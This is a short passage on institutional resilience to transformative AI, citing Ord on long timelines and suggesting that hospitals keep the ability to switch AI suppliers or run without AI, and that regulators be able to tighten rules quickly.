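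Being able to change course is useful whether transformative AI arrives early or late. Ord argues that the longer it takes, the less the world will resemble today's, which favours plans that don't depend on the current companies, technology or politicians. For a hospital, this could mean a contract that lets it change AI suppliers, and staff who can still do the work without AI. For a government, it could mean giving a regulator the power to tighten its rules without waiting for a new law.

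The evidence for this is weak, since Entrust's figure for crypto-agility is self-reported rather than tested. Y2K is slightly encouraging, since some organisations kept going by switching to manual operation. A hospital could test how well it would manage without its AI scheduling system by turning it off for a day, with staff ready to turn it back on.
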